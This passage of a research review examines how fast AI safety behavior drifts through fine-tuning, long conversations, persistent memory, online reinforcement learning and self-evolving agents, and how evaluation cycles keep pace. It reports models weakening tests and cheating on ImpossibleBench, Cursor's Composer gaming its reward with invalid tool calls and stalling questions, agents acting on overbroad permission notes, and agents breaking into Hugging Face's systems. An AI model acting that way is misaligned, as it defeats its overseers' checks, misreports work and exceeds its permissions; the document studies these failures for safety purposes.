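The change is fast in elapsed time. At the pace of Yang and colleagues' training runs, the 1,024 examples that DeepSeek-V3.1 saw before its last safe checkpoint would take about 25 minutes. The next 512 examples, which led to the misaligned version listed at step 12, would take about 12 minutes more, too little time for a review board to meet. A model that large would need many more processors to keep that pace. A service with 1,000 usable interactions an hour would collect the data in about an hour.

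But reviewers do not have to act during that interval, because a developer can test the saved checkpoints after training has finished, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. The developer needs to save checkpoints often enough, test each candidate before users receive it, and include questions outside the training task. Testing every four or five steps would have been enough for the insecure-code runs, but even that spacing could have missed the last safe checkpoint in the medical-advice runs.

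Such tests would be harder for a company to run. Schreiber and Goldstein knew that their data was bad and had a matching good dataset to train a comparison model on. A company whose data contains an unnoticed flaw has no such dataset, so it would have to compare each checkpoint with an earlier release and allow for the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

The outcome also depends on conditions that a developer may not know in advance. Among the models trained on insecure code, larger ones tended to be more affected (r = 0.67), and the open models that were consistently affected all had more than 200 billion weights. The correlation is based on 13 models, and the largest two could account for much of it. Small models can still be vulnerable to other data, since the medical advice misaligned one with four billion weights. Changing the random seed for Qwen3-235B moved the last safe checkpoint from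 step 24 to step 12, so a stopping point that was safe in one run may be too late in the next.

The choice of test questions can change the result more than the choice of judge. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions chosen beforehand. Judges disagree about individual answers, but when Nghiem and colleagues had a second model regrade their 36 main test runs, it agreed with the first on whether each run was dangerous or safe.

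Early stopping suits a single training run with a definite end, which a system that keeps learning from its users doesn't have. If the same flaw recurs in each day's data, an eight-step update may pass every test, but the next eight steps start from a model already changed by the first eight. The studies of early stopping did not test repeated updates like these, so their results give no reason to treat a safe checkpoint as evidence about later ones.

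## How far can behavior shift without any training?

An AI system can start answering harmful requests or acting without permission even though its weights haven't changed since its developer tested it. A long conversation can cause this, and so can notes the system saved in earlier sessions. Neither involves training, so there is no new checkpoint to test.

### Refusals late in a long conversation

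In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how context length affects refusals when nobody is pressing the model. They gave four models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding (roughly 150,000 English words). The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference text or descriptions of other tasks.

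Padding the end of harmful requests with random tokens moved two models' refusal rates in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to about 40%. xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives Grok's final rate as about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

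Some of this was a general loss of ability. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero, so Grok refused less at a length where it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's result is more worrying because it kept most of its ability. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks. Padding placed before the request is closer to an accumulated history, and it reduced performance more slowly in the two models compared. The main results may therefore exaggerate the effect of an ordinary long session.

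The damage is more consistent when the user keeps pressing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models against a persistent user, played by a second copy of the model being tested. The user pursued one harmful goal throughout each conversation, either specialized medical advice or information about building weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply.

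For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch to depth 11, with ten random seeds. For long ones, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations to depth 101 for each model and goal. Depth counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. The table shows the percentage of replies judged safe.

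| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline came within the first six replies, which take only minutes. In the long conversations, the classifier labeled more of the user's messages safe as time went on, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. More explicit requests therefore can't explain the whole decline, although users can still pursue a harmful goal through messages that look harmless. The replies may have kept getting worse because the conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so later replies could build on earlier concessions.

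Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone causes the decline, since repetition and earlier concessions also increase as a conversation gets longer. They tested only two requests and used a single automated judge. A long, friendly conversation followed by one harmful request might give quite different results.

### Drift that levels off

A decline over 50 replies suggests that behavior gets steadily worse as a conversation grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation can settle at a level instead. They compared a model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and served as the standard for keeping to the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They describe its change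 from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, g is the systematic push from the model's handling of the conversation, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g becomes negative when the divergence is large, the model moves back toward the standard, and the divergence fluctuates around a level where the pushes cancel out.

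To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b Dₜ

The average change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an estimated level of about 20.4. With reminders at two turns, this fell to 17.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it rose slightly from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

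These estimates come from a writing task of only eight turns, which leaves seven changes to fit. One fit contradicts the theory. The fitted line implies that the distance from the settling level is multiplied by 1 + b each turn, so it shrinks only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would make the divergence swing back and forth more widely each turn. The data support the simpler claim that divergence did not keep growing over a short conversation, but they are too few to establish what limits it.

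The experiments also did not measure safety. In the writing task, the models had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit while the user asked for something more casual. In the other task, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Reminders lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%. Dongre and colleagues distinguish losing track of the context from departing from intended values.

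Their result is therefore compatible with Salmani and Lewis's. The share of safe replies also fell quickly and then more slowly, as it would if it were approaching a plateau. But a plateau of 15% to 44% safe replies is far below what any developer would accept, so drift can be bounded and still become harmful early on.

### Memory that accumulates in ordinary use

Persistent memory carries a shift from one session into the next. Counting an agent's violations over several months of work doesn't show whether memory makes it less safe over time, because the work can change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company that was heading toward collapse. Violations increased, but they also increased for an assistant without memory, because the mail had become more sensitive.

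The researchers therefore kept the test the same and varied only the memory. They built an agent's memory from the first 200 interactions, froze it so the test could not change it, and sent the agent 40 test requests. They repeated this with the memory from the first 400 interactions, the first 600, and so on. An agent without memory answered the same requests under the same settings. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory answered unsafely, the agent without memory answered safely, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in memory.

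The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 harmless interactions. With most designs, violations rose as the memory grew. In the invented workplaces, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a design that kept mainly recent material stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the size of the effect in some designs, but violations still rose as memory grew, which suggests that the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

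Some violations came from summaries that combined harmless facts. In one example, the memory system turned one employee's £15,000 severance payment and another's £25,000 payment into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which none of the original messages supported.

These rates are probably inflated. The test used requests that had already caused a violation with at least one design in a pilot run, though a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. A human check of 855 pairs of answers also found that only half of the violations the automated judge had attributed to memory were real.

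Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rates equally at every memory size, so they cannot create a trend. But in their own check, the judge wrongly flagged 112 answers from agents with memory and only 35 from agents without it. If false alarms increase when agents have any memory, they may also increase as that memory grows. The Enron results are more reliable because the judge made few mistakes there. The rate still rose, though only to between 5% and 15%.

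A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. It needed no judge, because the researchers planted unique fake passwords and keys and checked whether any appeared in the agent's answers, files or logs. Each of the 20 tasks included a note the agent had written earlier about how to do the job, and following it uncritically would expose the secrets. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work.

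Exposures increased with the amount of surrounding memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, equivalent to two and six of the 20 tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions and makes access to secrets look routine. The first effect would be the same problem as padding in a long conversation, except that starting a new session does not clear the extra text.

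### Harmless notes with harmful effects

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that a single note in a model's memory can have large effects on its behavior. They tested six frontier models: five versions of Anthropic's Claude (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model first took part in a harmless scripted session and wrote a note about it. The researchers then gave the same model a new task in a fresh session, with or without the note. The right way to do the task did not depend on the note, so any harmful difference came from the model applying the note where it did not belong.

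In the first set of experiments, the model did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do list, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to go ahead without asking. Later tasks had much higher stakes and gave the model a reason to check with the user. In one, the model had to apply the settings for a payment run that would send $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs. With a note that the user did not want to confirm actions, it applied the settings in all ten.

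Another set of experiments used software tests, small programs that check whether other code works. In ten earlier sessions, the code was right and the test was out of date, so the model correctly updated the test. It recorded this method in its notes, much as agents do when they store experience to improve. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a defect, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. The proper response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The researchers counted how often the model changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

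They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The table shows results for the Claude models in percent, except the last column, which gives the rise in cheating in percentage points. The unsafe actions are from the everyday-life tasks.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, note | Weakened tests, no memory | Weakened tests, notes | Rise in cheating |
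|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 79.0 | 11.0 | 78.0 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 39.1 | 3.2 | 82.3 | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 57.6 | 12.0 | 76.8 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 41.2 | 45 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 5.3 | 1 |

Newer models were not always safer. Opus 4.8 took far fewer unsafe actions than Opus 4.7, but its cheating rose much more, from 29% to 74%. The cheating figures count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest, and memory changed how many runs reached it. Among finished runs only, Opus 4.7's increase is smaller, at seven points, and Fable 5's is larger, at 12. GPT-5.6 weakened 36% of the tests without memory and 96% with notes.

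The researchers also studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the earlier session, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. When given notes from such sessions, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. The effect on factual judgments was smaller, with Sonnet 4.6 missing 29.3% of the errors in users' mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%.

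When the earlier user had instead complained about feedback that let errors through, judgments shifted in the other direction. Four of the five Claude models then reported flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. These opposite shifts suggest that the notes did more than distract the models, since distraction should have affected judgments in the same way for both kinds of notes.

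Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 weakened more than half of the tests after just one earlier repair session. More sessions did not always lead to more weakened tests. Opus 4.8 weakened 8% of the tests after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after 15. Each figure is based on only six sets of notes, so differences in what the model happened to write may explain much of the variation.

Liang and colleagues chose later tasks to which the notes should not have applied, and they loaded each note automatically. A deployed system would search a much larger memory and might never retrieve the note. The experiments therefore show that a harmless session can cause a serious failure, but not how often this happens in real use.

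### One tested model and many variants

Many safety tests send each harmful request in a new session with no history, so they measure only the first reply of a model without memory. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, first replies were safe at least 85% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, such a test would have found unsafe actions in under 1% of cases. That rate would have been accurate for the fresh model but far too low for a user whose assistant had saved the note about skipping confirmation. Repeating the test every week would not help, because the weights would be the same and so would the result.

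A developer can test longer conversations before release. Memory is harder to test because each user's assistant has different notes, which in effect makes it a different variant of the system. Suppose a million people use an assistant with memory, and one in 1,000 has notes that cause harm. Testing every user's memory with 40 requests would mean generating 40 million answers, and the memories would have changed by the next day. A random sample of 1,000 users would include at least one affected person only 63% of the time. Even if reviewers found one, they would miss the other 999 or so. They would also have to handle notes about people's health, money and families.

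The variants have common causes because the same model writes all the notes and tends to make the same mistakes. This makes the problem more manageable. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, Claude models turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule in 69% to 94% of their notes about permission, depending on the model. A developer could run typical sessions before release, let the model write its notes, and test it with those notes loaded. This would find tendencies that affect many users but miss harm that depends on one person's unusual history.

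Memory also limits how far a single failure spreads, because a bad note usually affects one user or organization, while a bad set of weights reaches everyone who receives the update. The difference matters less if a new version of the model starts writing overly broad notes for everyone.

### Ending a conversation and deleting a memory

A behavior shift caused by a conversation needs little correction, because it ends with the conversation unless the system has saved something, and the user can start a new one at any time. Correcting the shift takes at most as long as the conversation lasts, though ending the conversation does not undo harm already done.

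A harmful memory stays until someone finds and removes it, and people can't reliably find it by reading the notes. Liang and colleagues had another model rate how broad a permission each note recorded. Notes rated narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but most of its results still got worse with memory. Running the same risky task with and without the note is a more reliable check, but someone first has to suspect the note and know which task to try.

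Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a way to catch some of these failures without finding the bad entry in advance. A monitor examines the request and the retrieved memories before the agent answers, and it can withhold memories that look dangerous. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the two invented workplaces, but it also raised many false alarms. Warning the model may not be enough. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that fixed instructions in the prompt were insufficient, although their tests include memories that an attacker planted.

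Deleting a note can also leave its source behind. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a raw transcript of the earlier session raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even without a note. An assistant that can still search the old conversation may keep some of the bad behavior, so there is a practical reason to follow OpenAI's advice to delete the original chat as well. With summaries, deleting the source can leave the derived information behind. For example, deleting the two messages about severance pay would not remove the range that the system derived from them.

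Erasing the assistant's whole memory is equivalent to a rollback. It restores the version the developer tested without retraining, but the user loses everything useful the assistant had learned. These experiments compared agents with and without memory, so they show what complete erasure would achieve but not whether removing one note is enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping stored memory small, reviewable and revocable, with explicit controls over deletion and over what the system may write. A smaller memory is easier to search, but a reviewer still needs a reason to search it.

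## How fast do systems that learn from use change?

Cursor can release new weights for its coding model Composer every five hours, trained on its customers' reactions. Training, testing and release run in a continuous loop, and nobody has to assemble a dataset and decide to train on it first. The pace of change therefore depends largely on how quickly usable reactions arrive.

### Inside Cursor's loop

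In each round of the loop, Cursor trains the model on users' responses to the current checkpoint and deploys the result if its test suites show no significant regressions. According to Jackson and colleagues, users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, so data for the next round soon starts arriving.

Cursor also has a technical reason to update its model quickly. Reinforcement learning works best when the responses it learns from come from the same version of the model that it adjusts. Training on responses from an older version is harder and more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to release each version to get good data for the next. With a week of review between versions, it would have to train more slowly or use older data.

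*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes an even shorter cycle for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the responses for another training step. At one step per cycle, 25 steps would take about two days. Guo and colleagues removed most refusals from small models in 25 steps, though a step on Tab's data may change a model much less.

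Jain illustrates the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to suggest nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it had the same kind of effect. Training changed how often the model makes suggestions as well as what it writes. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

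If update cycles run without pauses, a five-hour cycle would produce 144 versions of Composer in 30 days, and a two-hour cycle would produce 360 versions of Tab. The measured improvements are modest for so many versions. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

### Two unwanted habits

Composer also learned behavior that Cursor did not want. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a valid format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the behavior.

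Composer's other habit was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This habit was harder to recognize because a programmer may welcome a question when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged the model from asking more questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

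Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training. In simulation, cheating just raises the score, but real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report. The argument is fair for failures that users notice and dislike, but it doesn't cover behavior that pleases them, such as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o, or help with a harmful request, which the user has no reason to complain about.

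Neither of Composer's habits involved a lost refusal or an unauthorized action. Jackson and colleagues report no measurements of such safety failures, and the only test suite they name is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. The case therefore shows how often the weights can change, but not how fast safety behavior changes with them.

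### Agents that improve themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of experimental agents that learn from their own work. The agents retrained their own model, stored experience in memory, created or imported tools, or rearranged their workflow, the series of steps they follow to handle a task.

The researchers retrained models using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by trying to solve them. Every model they tested gave fewer safe answers afterward, even though its self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. They also trained two models with seven billion weights each for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the published curves are smoothed and could hide small jumps. In a separate test, an agent that operated a computer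 stopped avoiding phishing sites after it retrained itself.

Memory made one agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, without any change to its weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarized its strategies. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the lost refusals did not become successful attacks. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%.

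Workflow changes made an already unsafe system less safe. Over 20 rounds, an automatic search looked for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked safe, since it only wrote three answers independently and then combined them. But the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, so for a harmful request it could choose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

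The tool experiments have no comparable starting rate, so they don't show a decline. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across 25 cases, the models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction puts the rate at over 76%, but 76% was the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. These failures still matter because an agent that learns from use can save a flawed tool and carry the flaw into later work.

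Shao and colleagues also found a sudden change in a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its interactions and the ratings it received. They tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Each of the ten test answers moves the result by ten percentage points, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain. But an agent with 100 customers a day would reach its sixtieth within a day, and a test the evening before would have shown nothing wrong.

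### Experience from harmless work

An agent can become less safe even if users don't reward bad behavior. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but a memory system extracted lessons from each task and retrieved up to three of them for the next. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks they had not seen before.

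They also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the results by replacing the lessons with additional standing instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the five models in this comparison.

| Model | Web, before | Web, with lessons | Web, longer instructions | Household, before | Household, with lessons | Household, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
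| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

The web test has only 100 harmful tasks, so Claude's increase amounts to five tasks and could be chance. The pattern across models is stronger evidence, since every rate rose with the lessons. The comparison with longer instructions doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the added text and could include clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful. Two models were in fact safer on the household tasks with the longer instructions than at the start. Unrelated padding would have been a better control.

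Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the lessons that successful work produces, which all describe how to get something done and never when to stop. When they let an agent retrieve more lessons at once, it became less safe, although every lesson was harmless by itself.

Part of the decline, however, occurred because the agents became more competent. Depending on the model, in 18% to 39% of the household cases where a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the lesson had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. These agents had not lost any caution, since they had previously failed at the harmful task for lack of skill. On the web test, this accounted for at most 17% of the cases. A developer would still have to deal with the resulting harm.

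Zhao and colleagues tested the household agents after every 20 tasks and the web agents after every ten. Attack success rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, attack success against an agent based on Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or by about 20 cases out of 657, so most of this agent's unsafe behavior was present before it learned anything. An assistant that performs five tasks a day would need four days to complete 20, and an automated agent might need less than an hour.

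Real users also make harmful requests, so the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When memory contained examples of the agent carrying out such tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. Examples of refusals largely prevented the rise, even when mixed with examples of compliance, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A developer can therefore steer the drift by choosing what the system remembers.

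### One training task after another

Researchers in continual learning have long known that a model trained on a new task can lose its skill at an earlier one. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the earlier task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples of safe behavior, then fine-tuned it on math problems, movie-review classification or code, and compared several established ways to limit the loss of safety.

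Replay keeps a small store of old examples and trains on them alongside the new ones. The version that worked best overall, called DER, also stores the safe model's scores for possible next tokens and trains the updated model to reproduce them. Regularization needs no stored examples and instead penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier state. One form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimizes

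error on the new task + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value in the safe model, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Guo and colleagues used to study refusals, so the penalty is largest for the weights on which safe behavior depends most. Another form, learning without forgetting (LwF), keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model. The table shows attack success rates after harmless fine-tuning, in percent.

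| Method | Math | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Regularization (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Regularization (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Replay prevented nearly all the damage and lowered the score on math problems only from 24.8% to 22.0%. It needed 250 safety examples for 5,000 math problems. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) did almost as well on harmless data, but when a fifth of the training data was harmful, attacks on the LwF model succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for replay. But in a test with one-tenth harmful data, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, while the LwF model refused 3.0%.

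These results cover only one new task after safety training, but a system that learns from use faces many. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, attack success averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1% at the start, and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%. It averaged 16.6% for Qwen3-4B.

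Each average covers the checkpoints after all four tasks, so it doesn't show whether the damage grew from one task to the next. Bach and colleagues report that the rates varied widely between stages. Task order also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained Llama on randomly selected examples, its average was 31.9% in the original order and 7.8% when the medical questions came before the math. If each task had added a fixed amount of damage, the order would have changed the averages much less. A developer therefore can't predict the safety of a sequence by testing each task separately.

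Regularization was less reliable over this sequence. EWC cut the average for Qwen2.5 to 17.4% but hardly helped Llama, which still averaged 40.2%. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama did slightly worse with EWC than without it. Bach and colleagues did not test replay.

Their own method leaves out the training examples with the largest gradients, which would move the weights most. Many of these were questions with very short answers, which differ sharply from the long answers the models normally give. Selecting examples with medium-sized gradients lowered the averages substantially, to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%, and increased training time by about half. However, Qwen2.5 and Llama still answered about five times as many harmful requests as before the sequence began.

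Four tasks are also far fewer than the 144 versions that Cursor can produce in a month. Cursor's successive updates resemble each other more than math and medicine do, which might make each one less disruptive, or might push the model repeatedly in the same direction. The experiments with sequences don't show which is true, and replay's strong results come from a single update.

### How much of this is present practice

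Cursor described its method as unusual. In September 2025, Jain wrote that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release new models under new names every few months. He named no companies, and practices may have changed in the year since, so his remark doesn't show which large developers now update weights continually. Although it is one company's description of its competitors, it is a good reason not to treat the five-hour cycle as typical.

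A model can change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI updated it. Frequent updates also don't replace larger releases. Cursor still releases named versions of Composer, and it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For Composer 2, Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

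The concern about weights that change several times a day therefore already applies to Cursor's work in coding and may later apply to general assistants. The self-training and workflow experiments are further from ordinary products, because Shao and colleagues tested research systems. Changes through memory are already common, because widely used assistants store notes between sessions.

Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organizations and types of work. If 100 organizations each had their own model on a five-hour cycle, Cursor would have 480 new versions to test every day. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would make feedback less frequent and could slow each cycle.

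## How long do evaluation, release and audit cycles take?

Automated tests finish in hours, but outside evaluations take weeks or months, and company policies and laws allow up to a year between some reviews. If an audit happens once a year and lasts a month, a harmful change can go unexamined for up to 13 months.

### Tests before a release

Cursor's automated tests of each new Composer checkpoint fit within its five-hour release cycle. Adding a two-day human review of each checkpoint would make that cycle more than ten times as long.

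Developers of general-purpose models use both automated tests and expert testers, and they too feel pressure to be quick. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on severe risks, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation speeds up the tests but does less to shorten the time people need to interpret an odd result. Interpretation was the harder part when OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off.

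Short deadlines can also make the tests worse. According to Anthropic's public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), an early version of the policy, which sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, required evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic methods of this kind, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. A hurried test that leaves these out can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

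Outside testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Early access gives testers more time, but the model may change again before launch, so they have to repeat at least some tests on the final version.

Many outside evaluations started later than that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently, evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use new models internally long before they release them. Its main example is a July 2026 incident that a check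 of the final checkpoint could not have prevented. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic describes the idea in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). These evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, and talk directly to staff. They could then notice a harmful change before release, which would remove most of the wait for the next scheduled review.

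Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with employee-like access. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

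METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later, but the work took much longer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that her colleagues had worked on it "for the last few months". METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so. The assessment gives an idea of how long a deep investigation takes, but little information about drift in deployed models, because it concerned the speed of research at Anthropic.

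OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December.
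- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
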